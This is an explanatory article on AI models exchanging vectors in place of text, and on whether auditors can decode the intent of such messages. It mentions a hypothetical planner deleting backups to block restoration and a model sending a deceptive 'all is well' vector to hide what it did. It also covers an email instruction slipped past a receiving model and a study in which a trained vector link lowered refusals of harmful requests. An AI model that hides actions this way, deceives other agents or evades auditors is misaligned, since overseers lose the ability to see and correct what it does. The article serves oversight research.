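# Whether the Intent of a Vector Sent Between AI Models Can Be Decoded

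## How models exchange vectors instead of text

In latent communication, one AI model passes another its internal numerical values instead of a written message. The models are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers often put several of them on one job, with one drafting a plan, another looking for mistakes and another carrying the plan out. Normally these models exchange ordinary sentences, so a person can read the log to see how a decision came about. Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which the models send each other long lists of numbers instead, which nobody can understand just by looking at them. Whether some method can recover their meaning depends first on what exactly is sent and how the receiving model takes it in.

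### From text to numbers and back

A language model converts text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, before processing it. Software called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In most of the models discussed here, the vocabulary has between 30,000 and 150,000 entries. The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector per entry. This vector is the token's embedding, and it is the same wherever the token occurs. Each embedding has 1,024 numbers in the small model Qwen3-0.6B and several thousand in larger models.

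The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, often around thirty. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs a revised one that includes information from earlier tokens. These intermediate vectors are called activations, or hidden states. The embedding of "bank" is the same in every sentence, but after a few layers, its activation in a sentence about a river differs from its activation in a sentence about a loan.

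After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's activation by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and a temperature setting makes them sharper or flatter. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. It discards the rest of the distribution, including the probabilities of other likely tokens.

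The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when they are the same. Researchers use it to measure how much a model's next-token probabilities shift when they change something inside the model.

Layers mix information between tokens by attention. For each token, a layer computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, then averages those tokens' values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache. The cache holds all the information about the earlier text that the model uses when processing later tokens, but not the text itself.

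Some notation will serve for all the designs. A sender S has a context x (its instructions, the question, whatever else it has taken in) and computes a message m from it. A receiver R combines m with its own context z and produces an output y:

m = S(x)  y = R(z, m)

The message m is a string of tokens in an ordinary system and a message vector, or a sequence of them, in latent communication. Placing the vector or sequence inside the receiver is called injection. An auditor is a third party who wants to know what m means, and may have only m or may also have x, z and both models. The output y depends on the receiver's context z as well as on m, so the same message can have different effects on receivers with different contexts.

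### Four kinds of message vector

The earliest of these designs stays closest to text. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, staged debates in which two models answer the same question, exchange their answers and revise them. Their protocol, CIPHER, leaves out the step that picks a token. At each position the sender computes its usual probabilities p over the V tokens of the vocabulary, then averages all the token embeddings e with those probabilities as weights:

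m = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_V e_V

In one example, the model LLaMA-2-70B picked the digit "9" when the correct digit was "6". A text message would have carried only the "9", but the weighted average of token embeddings also gives some weight to the "6". The sender takes each average as its next input, building its answer one vector at a time. The whole sequence of vectors then goes into the receiver's prompt in place of token embeddings.

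Anyone with the embedding table can approximate a CIPHER message as text by replacing each vector with the nearest token, although the message was never text to begin with. The protocol uses the same lookup to produce the final answer and to stop generation when the nearest token is the end marker. Each vector is a weighted average of token embeddings, and how much the lookup loses depends on the temperature. Near zero, the average is almost identical to a single token's embedding, so the message is effectively text. At high temperatures, it approaches an average of the whole vocabulary. Pham and colleagues often got their best results by pairing a low-temperature debater with a high-temperature one, so the more useful partner was sometimes the less readable one. They also found that the averages helped mainly where the sender was unsure of the next token. CIPHER requires the models to share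 a tokenizer.

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Interlat, a system in which one model sends another its last-layer hidden states. The sender writes a plan, such as one for a household task in the simulated environment ALFWorld. For each token of the plan, the software collects the hidden state from which the sender computed that token's probabilities. A small trained network called an adapter rescales and translates the sequence of states, which then enters the receiver's input between two marker tokens. When the researchers removed the adapter, the success rate on familiar ALFWorld tasks fell from 70% to 4%.

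In this version, the sender writes out its plan as text, token by token, but the receiver never gets that text. One term of the training objective ties the vectors to the plan by penalising the receiver when its output probabilities given the vectors move away, in KL divergence, from those it would produce given the written plan. An auditor could at least ask for the plan and compare the vectors with it.

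Interlat's compressed version has no plan in words to ask for, because a separately trained model generates the message without choosing any tokens. It repeatedly feeds its own last hidden state back in as its next input and emits between 8 and 128 vectors.

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, send much less data, just a single vector, and inject it at a much deeper layer. The sender processes its prompt only up to layer 26, where the software copies the last token's activation. The receiver processes its own prompt up to the same layer and pauses. The software then adds the two last-token activations, averages them, or overwrites the receiver's with the sender's, and the receiver continues from there. Overwriting worked best in most of their coordination tests. For models whose internal spaces differ a lot, they also tried a linear map between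 the spaces, which they fitted once on about 3,000 general sentences.

In a toy game, the sender's prompt is "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens," and the receiver's prompt asks which country Alice is in. With no message, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Ramesh and Li used never got the answer right. It scored 69% with a written message and 78% with the transplanted activation. A single model given both prompts scored 84%. To send an activation, the sender stops before its output step, so it produces no words or word probabilities. The auditor would have only one vector from the middle of a computation.

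The largest messages are KV caches. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, which arranges copies of one model as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. Only the solver produces text. Each of the other three processes its prompt and then runs latent steps, typically 40 to 80 at the best settings. At each step, the software multiplies the final-layer hidden state by a fixed matrix, which brings it back into the range of ordinary embeddings, and uses the result as the next input. It then places the keys and values from every layer, for both the prompt and the latent steps, in front of the next model's own cache, layer by layer.

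Only part of a LatentMAS message therefore corresponds to text. An auditor with access to the system can look up the question and role instructions that produced the prompt's part of the cache, but the latent steps have no text to look up. Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless and prove that a model that loads the cache gives the same output as it would after recomputing the same keys and values from the same inputs. This result holds for copies of one model, and it does not establish what the keys and values mean.

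*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects two different models that receive the same question. A trained network, the fuser, combines the sender's cache with the receiver's and adds the result to the receiver's cache. A gate at each layer allows or blocks the addition. The auditor can read the question because it is text, but the sender passes on its processing of the question without producing any text.

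In the same paper, Fu and colleagues overwrote the receiver's cache with the translated cache of the sender. Average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was 20.7%, worse than guessing among four options. Adding a fused version to the receiver's own cache instead raised accuracy to 44.9%, and the gates raised it to 48.0%. In this design, m works as a correction to something the receiver already has, so an auditor who studied only the sender's contribution might miss part of the message.

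### What the builders hope to gain

Two criticisms of text recur in this literature. Text is slow because the sender produces one token at a time, running through all its layers for each, and the receiver must then process the tokens again. Text also discards the alternatives that the sender nearly chose. The reported gains address both problems.

| Design | Compared with | Reported saving | Reported effect on accuracy |
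|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER (Pham and colleagues) | Debate in text | None in computation | 0.5 to 5.0 points higher |
| Interlat, 8 vectors (Du and colleagues) | Its own full-length message | 9.19 s down to 0.39 s per message | Success on familiar tasks falls from 70% to 64–66% |
| Activation merging (Ramesh and Li) | Debate in text | Under a quarter of the computation | Up to 27% higher, lower on one test |
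| LatentMAS (Zou and colleagues) | The same team exchanging text | 70.8–83.7% fewer output tokens, 4 to 4.3 times faster | 2.8–4.6% higher on average |
| Cache-to-Cache (Fu and colleagues) | A written analysis from the sender | 2.5 times faster on average | 3.1–5.4% higher |

The reported gains depend on what each method is compared with. Interlat's 24-fold speed-up is relative to the version of Interlat that still writes out a plan. LatentMAS is about four times faster than four models exchanging text, but on most of the tests a single model working alone was faster than either, though less accurate. The 27% for activation merging is a relative gain, from 37% to 47% on a set of formal logic questions. On grade-school mathematics, the same pair of models scored 64% with merged activations and 75% with written debate. CIPHER saves no computation, as Ramesh and Li point out, because it sends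 one vector for every token it would have written.

The time savings are nonetheless easy to believe, because the mechanism is simple. In one Cache-to-Cache pairing, the sender wrote 80 tokens when the models communicated in text, and the exchange took 1,596 milliseconds. When the models used caches instead, the sender wrote no tokens and the exchange took 445 milliseconds, including 90 for fusing the caches. The accuracy gains are smaller. Pham and colleagues measured CIPHER's gains on models of 30 to 70 billion parameters, but the gains reported for the other designs come mostly from models with 14 billion or fewer, some with under a billion. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen such methods, does not rank them because hardware, test material and definitions of delay differ from paper to paper.

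### Fifteen bits and forty thousand bits

Papers in this field often compare a token's 15 bits with a hidden state's 40,000. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Fifteen bits can identify one entry in a vocabulary of 32,768, so a token from such a vocabulary can carry at most 15 bits. The larger figure measures the computer memory a hidden state takes up. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, a 2025 review of how models compute without words, considers a hidden state of 2,560 numbers stored in 16 bits each. That comes to 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as much as a token. Du and colleagues repeat the comparison. Liu also puts the capacity at more than 40,000 bits, but starts from 4,096 numbers of 32 bits each, which comes to 131,072 bits.

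Zou and colleagues reach a much lower figure. They assume that a hidden state is a combination of independent units of meaning, each of which is present, absent or present in the negative, so each unit carries about 1.6 bits. A vector of 2,560 numbers then carries about 4,060 bits. They divide this by the 17 bits of a token from that model's larger vocabulary and claim that a latent step can be 235.7 times as efficient as text. For larger models their figure rises to 471.4. Two estimates for vectors of the same length therefore differ by a factor of ten, entirely because of how many states they count for each number. Neither estimate is based on a measurement of what any model sent.

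A vector's storage size is only an upper limit on how much information it contains. A photograph of a note with the word "yes" on it may take up several megabytes, but the note still has only one word on it. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, a 2026 information-theoretic analysis, gives a more realistic figure by counting only the bits in each number that survive noise and rounding, though this is still an upper limit.

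The notation gives a tighter limit. If the sender computes the message m from the context x by a fixed procedure, there cannot be more distinct messages than distinct contexts. The sentence about Alice and the Acropolis is roughly ten tokens long, so at 17 bits a token, the vector computed from it can carry at most about 170 bits, however many thousand numbers it contains. The receiver needs only the name of a country, which takes under 8 bits because there are about 200 countries.

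Interlat's compression results support the same conclusion. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, the receiver succeeded 62% of the time without any message and 70% with the full sequence of hidden states. With eight vectors from the trained compressor, under 2% of the original length, it succeeded 66% of the time. The compressed message kept about half of the improvement, though results vary by a point or two between runs.

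The comparison also understates how much text can carry, because real messages contain more than one token. Liu concedes that a message of many tokens can carry much more than 15 bits; 300 tokens can carry up to 4,500. This is mildly encouraging for an auditor, because the useful content of a message vector may well fit into a sentence or two. But a vector can hold enough information that a sentence or two could also miss a great deal, and the auditor can't determine which is the case from the vector's size.

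### Research method or working product

As of October 2026, latent communication looks like a research method. Du and colleagues call their work a feasibility study, and the protocols that companies have promoted for connecting agents and tools, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, carry text. The main practical obstacle is that all four kinds of message require access to the models' internals. Ramesh and Li note that their method does not work with models that customers can use only through a company's interface, and Du and colleagues note the same of theirs. The experiments therefore use models with published weights, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families.

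*Latent Cache Flow*, an abstract from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, states that language-model agents communicate by text today. It describes earlier designs as far from practical use. Cache-to-Cache, for example, needs both models to have the same context, which cooperating agents rarely have, and its adapter takes up 956 megabytes. The abstract proposes a 13-megabyte replacement that sends a summary of what the receiver lacks, and reports that it was 8.5 times faster than text in early results.

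Other researchers are still working on the basic engineering of LatentMAS. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) tries to shrink the caches, which now make up most of what the models exchange. Two papers from October 2026 build on the same pipeline. *SkillMem* (2026) adds an external memory of skills, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) looks for the layers most worth sending.

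Commercial systems store and reuse KV caches, and this reuse can be mistaken for models sending each other messages. A server may keep the cache of a long prompt so that it does not have to process the prompt again for the next question. Liu separates this reuse from messages between models, and the distinction matters for an audit because the server's operator can read the prompt. Published papers cannot settle whether a company that runs both sender and receiver on its own machines also has them exchange vectors. Such a company would have all the access it needs and no obligation to announce it.

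## What decoding an intent would require

The intent of a message can mean its content, whether it commands or reports, the sender's goal, or what the message will cause the receiver to do. A method that identifies one of these may not identify the others. Suppose an auditor has a message vector, both models, and a decoder that turns the vector into the words "delete the backups". The auditor still can't tell whether the sender's goal is to have the backups deleted, because the words could be an order or a line copied from somebody's email.

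### One sentence, four uses

| "Delete the backups" as | Situation | What the sender may be after |
|---|---|---|
| an order | A planning model tells a model with access to the storage system what to do next | Free disk space, or stop anyone restoring an earlier version |
| a report | A user asks what step four of a maintenance script does, and the model answers | An accurate description |
| a quotation | A model summarising an inbox copies a line from a stranger's email | Let the next model judge the email, or slip the instruction past it |
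| a warning | A user asks what will happen if she runs an unfamiliar script | Keep her from running it |

The rows have the same content but differ in force, which is whether the message is a command, a report, a question or a warning. The philosopher J. L. Austin drew this distinction in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). He separated saying something from what a speaker does in saying it, such as ordering or promising, and both from the effect on the listener. John Searle, in *Speech Acts* (1969), wrote the first two as F(p), a force F applied to a proposition p. "Sam smokes habitually" and "Does Sam smoke habitually?" have the same p but different F.

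The purpose of an order is separate from its content, because two senders can give the same order for different reasons. The effect of a message also depends on the receiver. If a sender quotes a stranger's email that says to delete the backups, the receiving model may delete them, even though the sender was only passing on what the stranger wrote.

In his 1957 article *Meaning*, Paul Grice distinguished two senses of the word. In one, spots mean measles because they are a sign of it, and nobody intends anything by them. In the other, on Grice's account, a speaker means something by trying to get a listener to believe or do something, partly through the listener's recognising the attempt. Grice gave the example of someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near a murder scene so that a detective will suspect the handkerchief's owner. The detective may form the intended belief, but nobody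 has told him anything, and the plan would fail if he recognised it.

By this standard, many message vectors look more like evidence than remarks. In Ramesh and Li's game about Alice at the Acropolis, the software copies an activation out of a model as it reads a sentence. Nothing in that model's prompt mentions a receiver, so it's hard to see how the model could be trying to make a receiver believe anything. The receiver can use the vector as good evidence of what the sender has read, but there may be no communicative intention to decode.

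*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes similar steps within a single system. A method that finds only the concepts *kill* and *humans* in a model's activations cannot distinguish "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans". To tell them apart, it must recover a proposition, which combines the concepts into something true or false. It must also determine whether the model holds that proposition as a goal, as a belief, with some probability, or as a supposition whose consequences it is working out. For example, to plan a recovery, a model might suppose that someone has deleted the backups, which is very different from having the goal of deleting them.

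Chalmers proposes that researchers work towards a "thought log", a running list of such attitudes. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then adopts the goal of making that move. He avoids the dispute over whether machines have minds by using a loose sense of "goal", in which even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. This loose sense is enough for an auditor, because knowing a system's goals in this sense helps to predict what it will do.

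### The argument for auditing by decoding

The case for auditing latent communication by decoding it rests on four premises:

1. The vector fixes a statement.
2. A decoder can find that statement.
3. The statement reveals the sender's purpose.
4. The decoder is right often enough for the auditor to rely on it.

Experiments on inversion, which recovers the text a vector was computed from, help show whether decoders can find the statement. The premise about purpose fails even with a perfect decoder, so no experiment is needed to reject it. Suppose the decoder correctly returns "delete the backups" and labels it an order. The planner may have sent that order to free disk space at a user's request, or to destroy the only copies from which engineers could restore an earlier version of the system, and the decoder's output would be the same in both cases.

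To tell these apart, the auditor has to know what instructions the planner had, whether it had information about other copies, and what it does when the disk is half empty. Chalmers mentions a rule of thumb that a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. On this view, a purpose is a pattern across many actions and beliefs, so a single message is only one piece of evidence for it.

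The obvious reply is that text has the same limitation. Someone who reads "delete the backups" in an ordinary log also has to work out why the sender wrote it, and people do this with each other's emails every day. If written logs are acceptable for audits despite this, it is unfair to require that a decoded vector reveal its purpose by itself. The argument should then use a weaker premise, that the decoded statement, together with the surrounding facts, is about as good a guide to purpose as a written message would be. This reply seems right, since no form of communication meets the stricter standard.

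But an auditor reading a log in English already knows what "delete" means. Its meaning depends on how millions of people use the word, so the auditor didn't have to learn it from the two models under audit. English also often marks whether a line is a command, a report or a quotation, through the imperative, the past tense or quotation marks. If two auditors disagree about a line, they can show it to a third.

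A message vector has no public that shares its meaning. Its role depends on the weights of the sender, the receiver and any adapter between them. Removing the adapter made Interlat's receivers fail almost every time. An auditor therefore has to learn what a vector means from the same systems she doesn't yet trust.

This advantage is limited because a sender can mislead in English. Chalmers observes that a model's written reasoning is "pre-interpreted", since it is already in words, but often misdescribes the process that produced the answer and omits much of it. So a text log is a good record of how any reader would understand the message, but a weaker record of why the model sent it.

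Vectors from different models also share some structure. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares the activations of different models that read the same sentences. One of its measures, representational similarity analysis, tests whether sentences that lie close together in one model also lie close together in another. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Across 750 sentences, the score was 0.47 when both models read the same text and 0.44 when one of them read a paraphrase. It fell to 0.22 when one model read the same words in scrambled order, so shared vocabulary explains only part of the agreement.

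This gives some hope that what the auditor learns from one model will apply to another. But the resemblance is partial and is between models reading human text, so two models trained together to exchange vectors could drift away from it.

### An effect that nobody intended

The premise about purpose has another weakness, which the comparison with text doesn't remove. A message can do harm that no one intended. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, connected a Llama model to a Qwen model, each with about 3 billion parameters. In one version, the models exchanged text. In the other, a small network, which they call a link, mapped the sender's hidden states into the receiver's input space. The researchers trained the link on harmless questions and answers and left both language models unchanged.

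They then gave both versions harmful requests from four standard tests and scored the answers for compliance from 0 to 100. The average score was 4.4 with text and 31.1 with the link. The probability that the receiver began its answer with a refusal was 0.84 when it received text and 0.29 when it received vectors. The link also raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 51.5% to 65.3%, as its designers intended.

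Huzaifa and colleagues tentatively suggest that the training rewarded the link for getting questions answered but not for preserving refusals. The comparison doesn't show that the vectors caused the rise, because the text version had no trained part. Some of the rise may come from training for helpfulness, regardless of the medium.

Neither the models nor the people who trained the link needed a harmful purpose for the system to become less safe. An auditor could correctly decode the link's output as a helpful plan, correctly identify the sender's purpose, and still approve a system that complies with harmful requests far more often. To find the problem, the auditor has to test the receiver's behaviour directly.

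### Defining meaning by belief

The argument for decoding also assumes that each vector expresses a specific statement, which requires an account of when a vector and a sentence mean the same thing. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) offers a precise one. Its agents are small neural networks that learn to play cooperative games while sending each other vectors of 64 numbers. In one game, two cars that cannot see each other have to reach their goals without colliding. The vectors might give exact coordinates, or they might only indicate that a car is entering the intersection. Nobody speaks both the agents' language and a human one, so there is no bilingual dictionary in which to look up what the vectors mean.

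Andreas and colleagues therefore define meaning by what a listener could conclude about the speaker. Two messages mean the same if they lead to the same beliefs about the speaker's state in every context in which they occur. Let x be the sender's state, z the receiver's context and m the message. A listener who knows how likely the sender is to produce m in each state can apply Bayes' rule:

β(x | m, z) = p(m | x) p(x, z) / Σₓ′ p(m | x′) p(x′, z)

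The sum in the denominator runs over every state x′ that the sender might be in. The same rule gives the belief that a sentence s would produce. The mismatch between m and s is the KL divergence from one belief to the other, averaged over the situations in which speakers are likely to use the messages:

q(m, s) = E[ Σₓ β(x | m, z) ln( β(x | m, z) / β(x | s, z) ) ]

The best translation of m is the sentence with the smallest q.

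As an example, take a single context and two equally likely states: the other car is in the intersection, or it is not. Senders produce a certain vector nine times as often when they are in the intersection, so receiving it raises the probability of that state from 0.5 to 0.9. People say "I'm crossing" four times as often when they are in the intersection, so hearing it raises the probability to 0.8. The mismatch is

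0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. A sentence that left the probability at 0.5 would have a mismatch of 0.368 nats, and one that lowered it to 0.1 would have a mismatch of 1.758 nats. "I'm crossing" is easily the best of the three, although it leaves the listener less sure than they should be.

Andreas and colleagues also prove that the listener loses little reward when a translation's mismatch is small. In a simplified game with one message, one action and rewards between 0 and 1, a listener who chooses its best action loses at most √(2D) on average if the mismatch is no greater than D. For a mismatch of 0.037 nats, the limit is about 0.27. The loss may be zero, since a driver who brakes whenever the other car is probably in the way will brake whether that probability is 0.8 or 0.9. But a driver who brakes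 only above 0.85 would brake after receiving the vector and not after receiving the sentence.

"Translating Neuralese" considers defining a message's meaning by the listener's behaviour, but rejects the idea. In an example, one language has a name for every shape, while the other has only the words "few" and "many" for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of a target shape. The target is a large hexagon, and the other possible shapes are a large one with few sides and a small one with many. "Many" is the more accurate translation of "hexagon", but it leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull. "Few" makes the listener pull the right lever by giving it a false belief about the shape. This matters to auditors because a translator that aims only to reproduce a message's effects may have to misreport the message's content.

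### How well belief-based translation worked

The researchers tested the method on the driving game and on two games in which a listener must pick out a colour or a picture of a bird. For the driving game, they recorded nearly 400 games between paid human players, who exchanged over 2,000 messages in English. The translator chose among phrases people had used. One rival method chose phrases at random, and another chose the phrase people used most often in the states where the vector occurred. The second rival can choose a common phrase that conveys little, whereas the belief-based method can choose a rare phrase if it fits.

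Belief-based translation beat both alternatives on colours and birds, but its results on driving were weak. In the driving test, the listener received a message and two possible states and had to say which state the sender had been in, so guessing would be right half the time. A listener that stood in for a human was right 57% of the time with translated vectors and 77% of the time with messages that people had written. The agents were right 85% of the time with their own vectors, so the translation had lost most of what the vectors conveyed to another agent.

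The stand-in for a human was a simple program that ignored word order, and it agreed with real people's judgements on 77% of driving examples. A person might therefore have scored somewhat higher or lower than 57%.

These are real messages between models, which is rare in research on decoding, but the method would be hard to apply to language models. It requires sampling the states the sender might be in and estimating how likely each one is to produce the vector. This is feasible for a car in a small simulated world, but a language model's state includes everything it has read, and nobody can list all the possible states. The method also picks from a fixed list of phrases, so it assigns the closest phrase even to a vector with no human equivalent.

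The list of states must also include the ones the auditor wants to tell apart. The method could in principle distinguish a planner that is freeing disk space from one that is hiding evidence, if the list included both goals and the auditor knew how often each led to the vector. But an auditor who knew that would already know a good deal about the sender's purposes.

The definition also recovers meaning in the sense that spots mean measles, as evidence of the sender's state. Suppose a model has learned to send a certain vector whenever it has deleted the backups, and the receiver always takes this vector to mean "all is well". A translation based on the sender's true state would be "I have deleted the backups". This would be very useful to an auditor because it exposes the deception, but it leaves out what the sender was trying to make the receiver believe. The problem doesn't arise in the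 games because both players share a reward and have no reason to deceive each other.

### Whether there is one right translation

W. V. Quine's argument for the indeterminacy of translation is an objection to the idea that a vector fixes any statement at all. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language has no known relatives. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the speaker's behaviour would also fit "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit" if the linguist translated other words to match. Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

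Message vectors seem to be an easy target for this. The belief-based definition does not distinguish between two sentences that lead to the same beliefs about the sender's state, even if they differ in other ways. There may be many such pairs if the auditor's list of states is coarse.

One response is that the auditor has more evidence than the linguist. Chalmers contrasts projects like Quine's, which work from behaviour, with that of David Lewis, who in 1974 asked how to get from all the physical facts about a person to that person's beliefs, desires and meanings. Lewis's project was imaginary for people, because nobody has all the facts about a brain, but an auditor can have nearly all the facts about an AI model's computation, including the weights and every activation. Quine would not have accepted this response, since he held that even all the physical facts do not determine translation.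 Chalmers also points out that a model's computation may not be enough, because on most theories content depends partly on the environment. For example, an auditor cannot tell from the weights which backups "the backups" refers to.

A better response is that the auditor can use either of two translations of a vector if both predict the same behavior from the sender and receiver in every situation. Both translations would then also give the same prediction about whether the backups survive. Similarly, a hunter who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" will set the same traps as one who translates it as "undetached rabbit part".

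An auditor should worry about cases where two possible intents fit the same evidence but predict different behaviour. "The planner wants disk space" and "the planner wants to hide something" both fit a single deletion, but they predict different behaviour when there is plenty of space. The auditor lacks the evidence to choose between them, and more observation can reduce that shortage. Quine's argument gives the auditor a reason to look for a translation that gets the important predictions right, rather than for the one correct translation.

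### Losing the word "not"

A translation that turns "do not delete the backups" into "delete the backups" fails whatever standard the auditor adopts. Some of the best evidence on such errors comes from text embeddings, vectors that represent a whole sentence or passage and that developers use mainly for search. An embedding holds a whole statement in a single list of numbers, as a message must in a design that sends only one vector, although embeddings are not themselves messages between models. Software usually compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

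*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audited a check meant to stop software agents from changing an instruction's meaning when they reword it. The check compared the embeddings of the two versions and raised an alarm if their similarity fell below 0.60. It never raised an alarm, accepting all 15 faithful rewrites and all 56 that changed the meaning. When "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", the similarity was 0.96. The check did worst on changed quantities and on changes from "must" to "should", which alter the force of an instruction but leave its content nearly intact.

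Part of the explanation is that reversing an instruction usually takes one word, while a good paraphrase replaces most of the words, so a measure that responds to wording will rate the reversal as closer to the original. When Frias matched the amount of changed wording, the two strongest of the nine embedding set-ups did much better, scoring a paraphrase above a reversal with a probability of 0.79 to 0.90, where chance is 0.5. The set-up in the audited check stayed close to chance. These figures are rough because the samples were small, with ten pairs of sentences per condition, and only one person labelled them.

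*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger test on 29 embedding models, most small and now fairly old. It took pairs of paraphrases and used software to change the meaning of one sentence while keeping most of its wording. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" might become "The tiger bites the snake". The models should have scored the true paraphrase as closer to the original than the altered sentence. They failed to do so in 29% of cases with an added negation and 21% of cases with swapped roles. The models were usually right, but an auditor could hardly accept a one-in-five chance of error about who did what to whom.

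Training can reduce the problem, but it lowers search quality. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained four embedding models to push such altered sentences away from the originals. The models separated negations better, but role swaps remained hard to distinguish. Search quality fell by 8–9% in three small models and by 40% in a larger one. The researchers' explanation is that, for search, a sentence's vector must lie close to the vectors of its main words, which pushes it towards something like their sum. The sum is the same whatever order the words are in, so it doesn't record who bit whom.

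A vector can contain information about a "not" even when a similarity score barely responds to the word. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines the text half of a model that matches captions to images. Adding "not" to a concept shifted the vector by about 31% of its length, in a broadly similar direction for different concepts. A decoder that looked for this direction could detect the negation, while a comparison of overall similarity would mostly miss it. It may be harder to tell which concept the "not" applies to. In two models that match text to sounds, *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that the vectors preserved which sounds a sentence mentioned better than which of them it negated.

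The activations inside language models seem to do better. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six models pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models preferred the right answer on only 45–58% of the negated prompts, and sometimes completed the second example with "bird". Yet in 95–98% of pairs, the negation shifted the model's preference toward the right answer, though often not far enough for the model to choose it.

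Zhou and colleagues traced the errors to attention in the later layers, which favoured words that commonly go with the concept whether or not the prompt negated it. When they switched off some of that attention in a Llama model, its accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. In the two models they studied in detail, the middle layers had already combined "not" with the concept, so that "not gas" favoured words for solids and liquids.

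An activation from the middle of a model may therefore encode a negation that the model's written answer would have left out. An auditor who decoded it correctly would have a better record of the sender's processing than a text log. She would still have to find out whether the receiver acts on the negation or ignores it, because the receiver's later layers may have the same weakness as the sender's.

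## Recovering source text from a vector

Auditing by decoding requires a method for turning a vector into a statement, and inversion is the most direct candidate. Researchers have studied it mainly as a threat to privacy. Companies store text embeddings in large search databases, often assuming that embeddings are safer to keep than documents, which is false if a thief can turn them back into text. The same techniques would help an auditor, but most of the experiments use search embeddings of short English passages, so they are only indirect evidence about messages between models.

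### Guessing and correcting

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov, Shmatikov and Rush, 2023) describes vec2text, the best-known inversion method. Although an attacker can't run the encoder, the model that produces the embeddings, in reverse, they can run it on a guess and check how close the guess's embedding is to the stolen one.

Call the encoder φ and the stolen embedding e. The procedure is:

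1. A trained model, the inverter, takes e and writes a first guess, x.
2. The attacker runs x through the encoder to get φ(x).
3. A second trained model, the corrector, takes e, φ(x), the difference e − φ(x) and the words of x, and writes a new guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times in the strongest tests.

The attacker can also carry several candidate texts from round to round and keep the ones whose embeddings lie closest to e.

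Most of the success comes from correcting the first guess. In the 2023 paper, the first guess never matched a 32-token Wikipedia passage exactly. Fifty rounds of correction raised exact matches to 41%, and keeping several candidates in each round raised them to 92%. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with the released models and got 59% and 94%, respectively.

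### Length, subject and noise

Recovery is much worse on longer texts. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure how many short word sequences two texts share, with 100 for identical texts. The encoder is OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002.

| Collection | Average tokens | BLEU, 2023 paper | BLEU, Seputis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora (questions) | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Signal1M (tweets) | 24 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
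| MS MARCO (web passages) | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Climate-Fever (Wikipedia) | 73 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| BioASQ (biomedical abstracts) | 127 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| TREC-News (news articles) | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

The inverter was trained on MS MARCO but did almost as well on Climate-Fever passages of the same length. This suggests that length matters more than subject, although the reproduction used only 200 texts per collection. Shorter passages are not always easier to recover, however. When Seputis and colleagues cut MS MARCO passages to 32 tokens, the same inverter recovered under 5% of them exactly, and they have no clear explanation for this.

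In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text for three encoders. They held length roughly constant by testing it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, using 800 texts of each kind and at most five rounds of correction. Ignoring capitals and stray spaces, they recovered 47% of health-related instructions, 25% of general instructions, 14% of Wikipedia passages and 10% of code snippets from the vectors of OpenAI's newer text-embedding-3-small. The rates ranged from 7% to 32% for Mistral's commercial encoder and from 6% to 15% for GTR-base, the older open encoder from the Wikipedia test.

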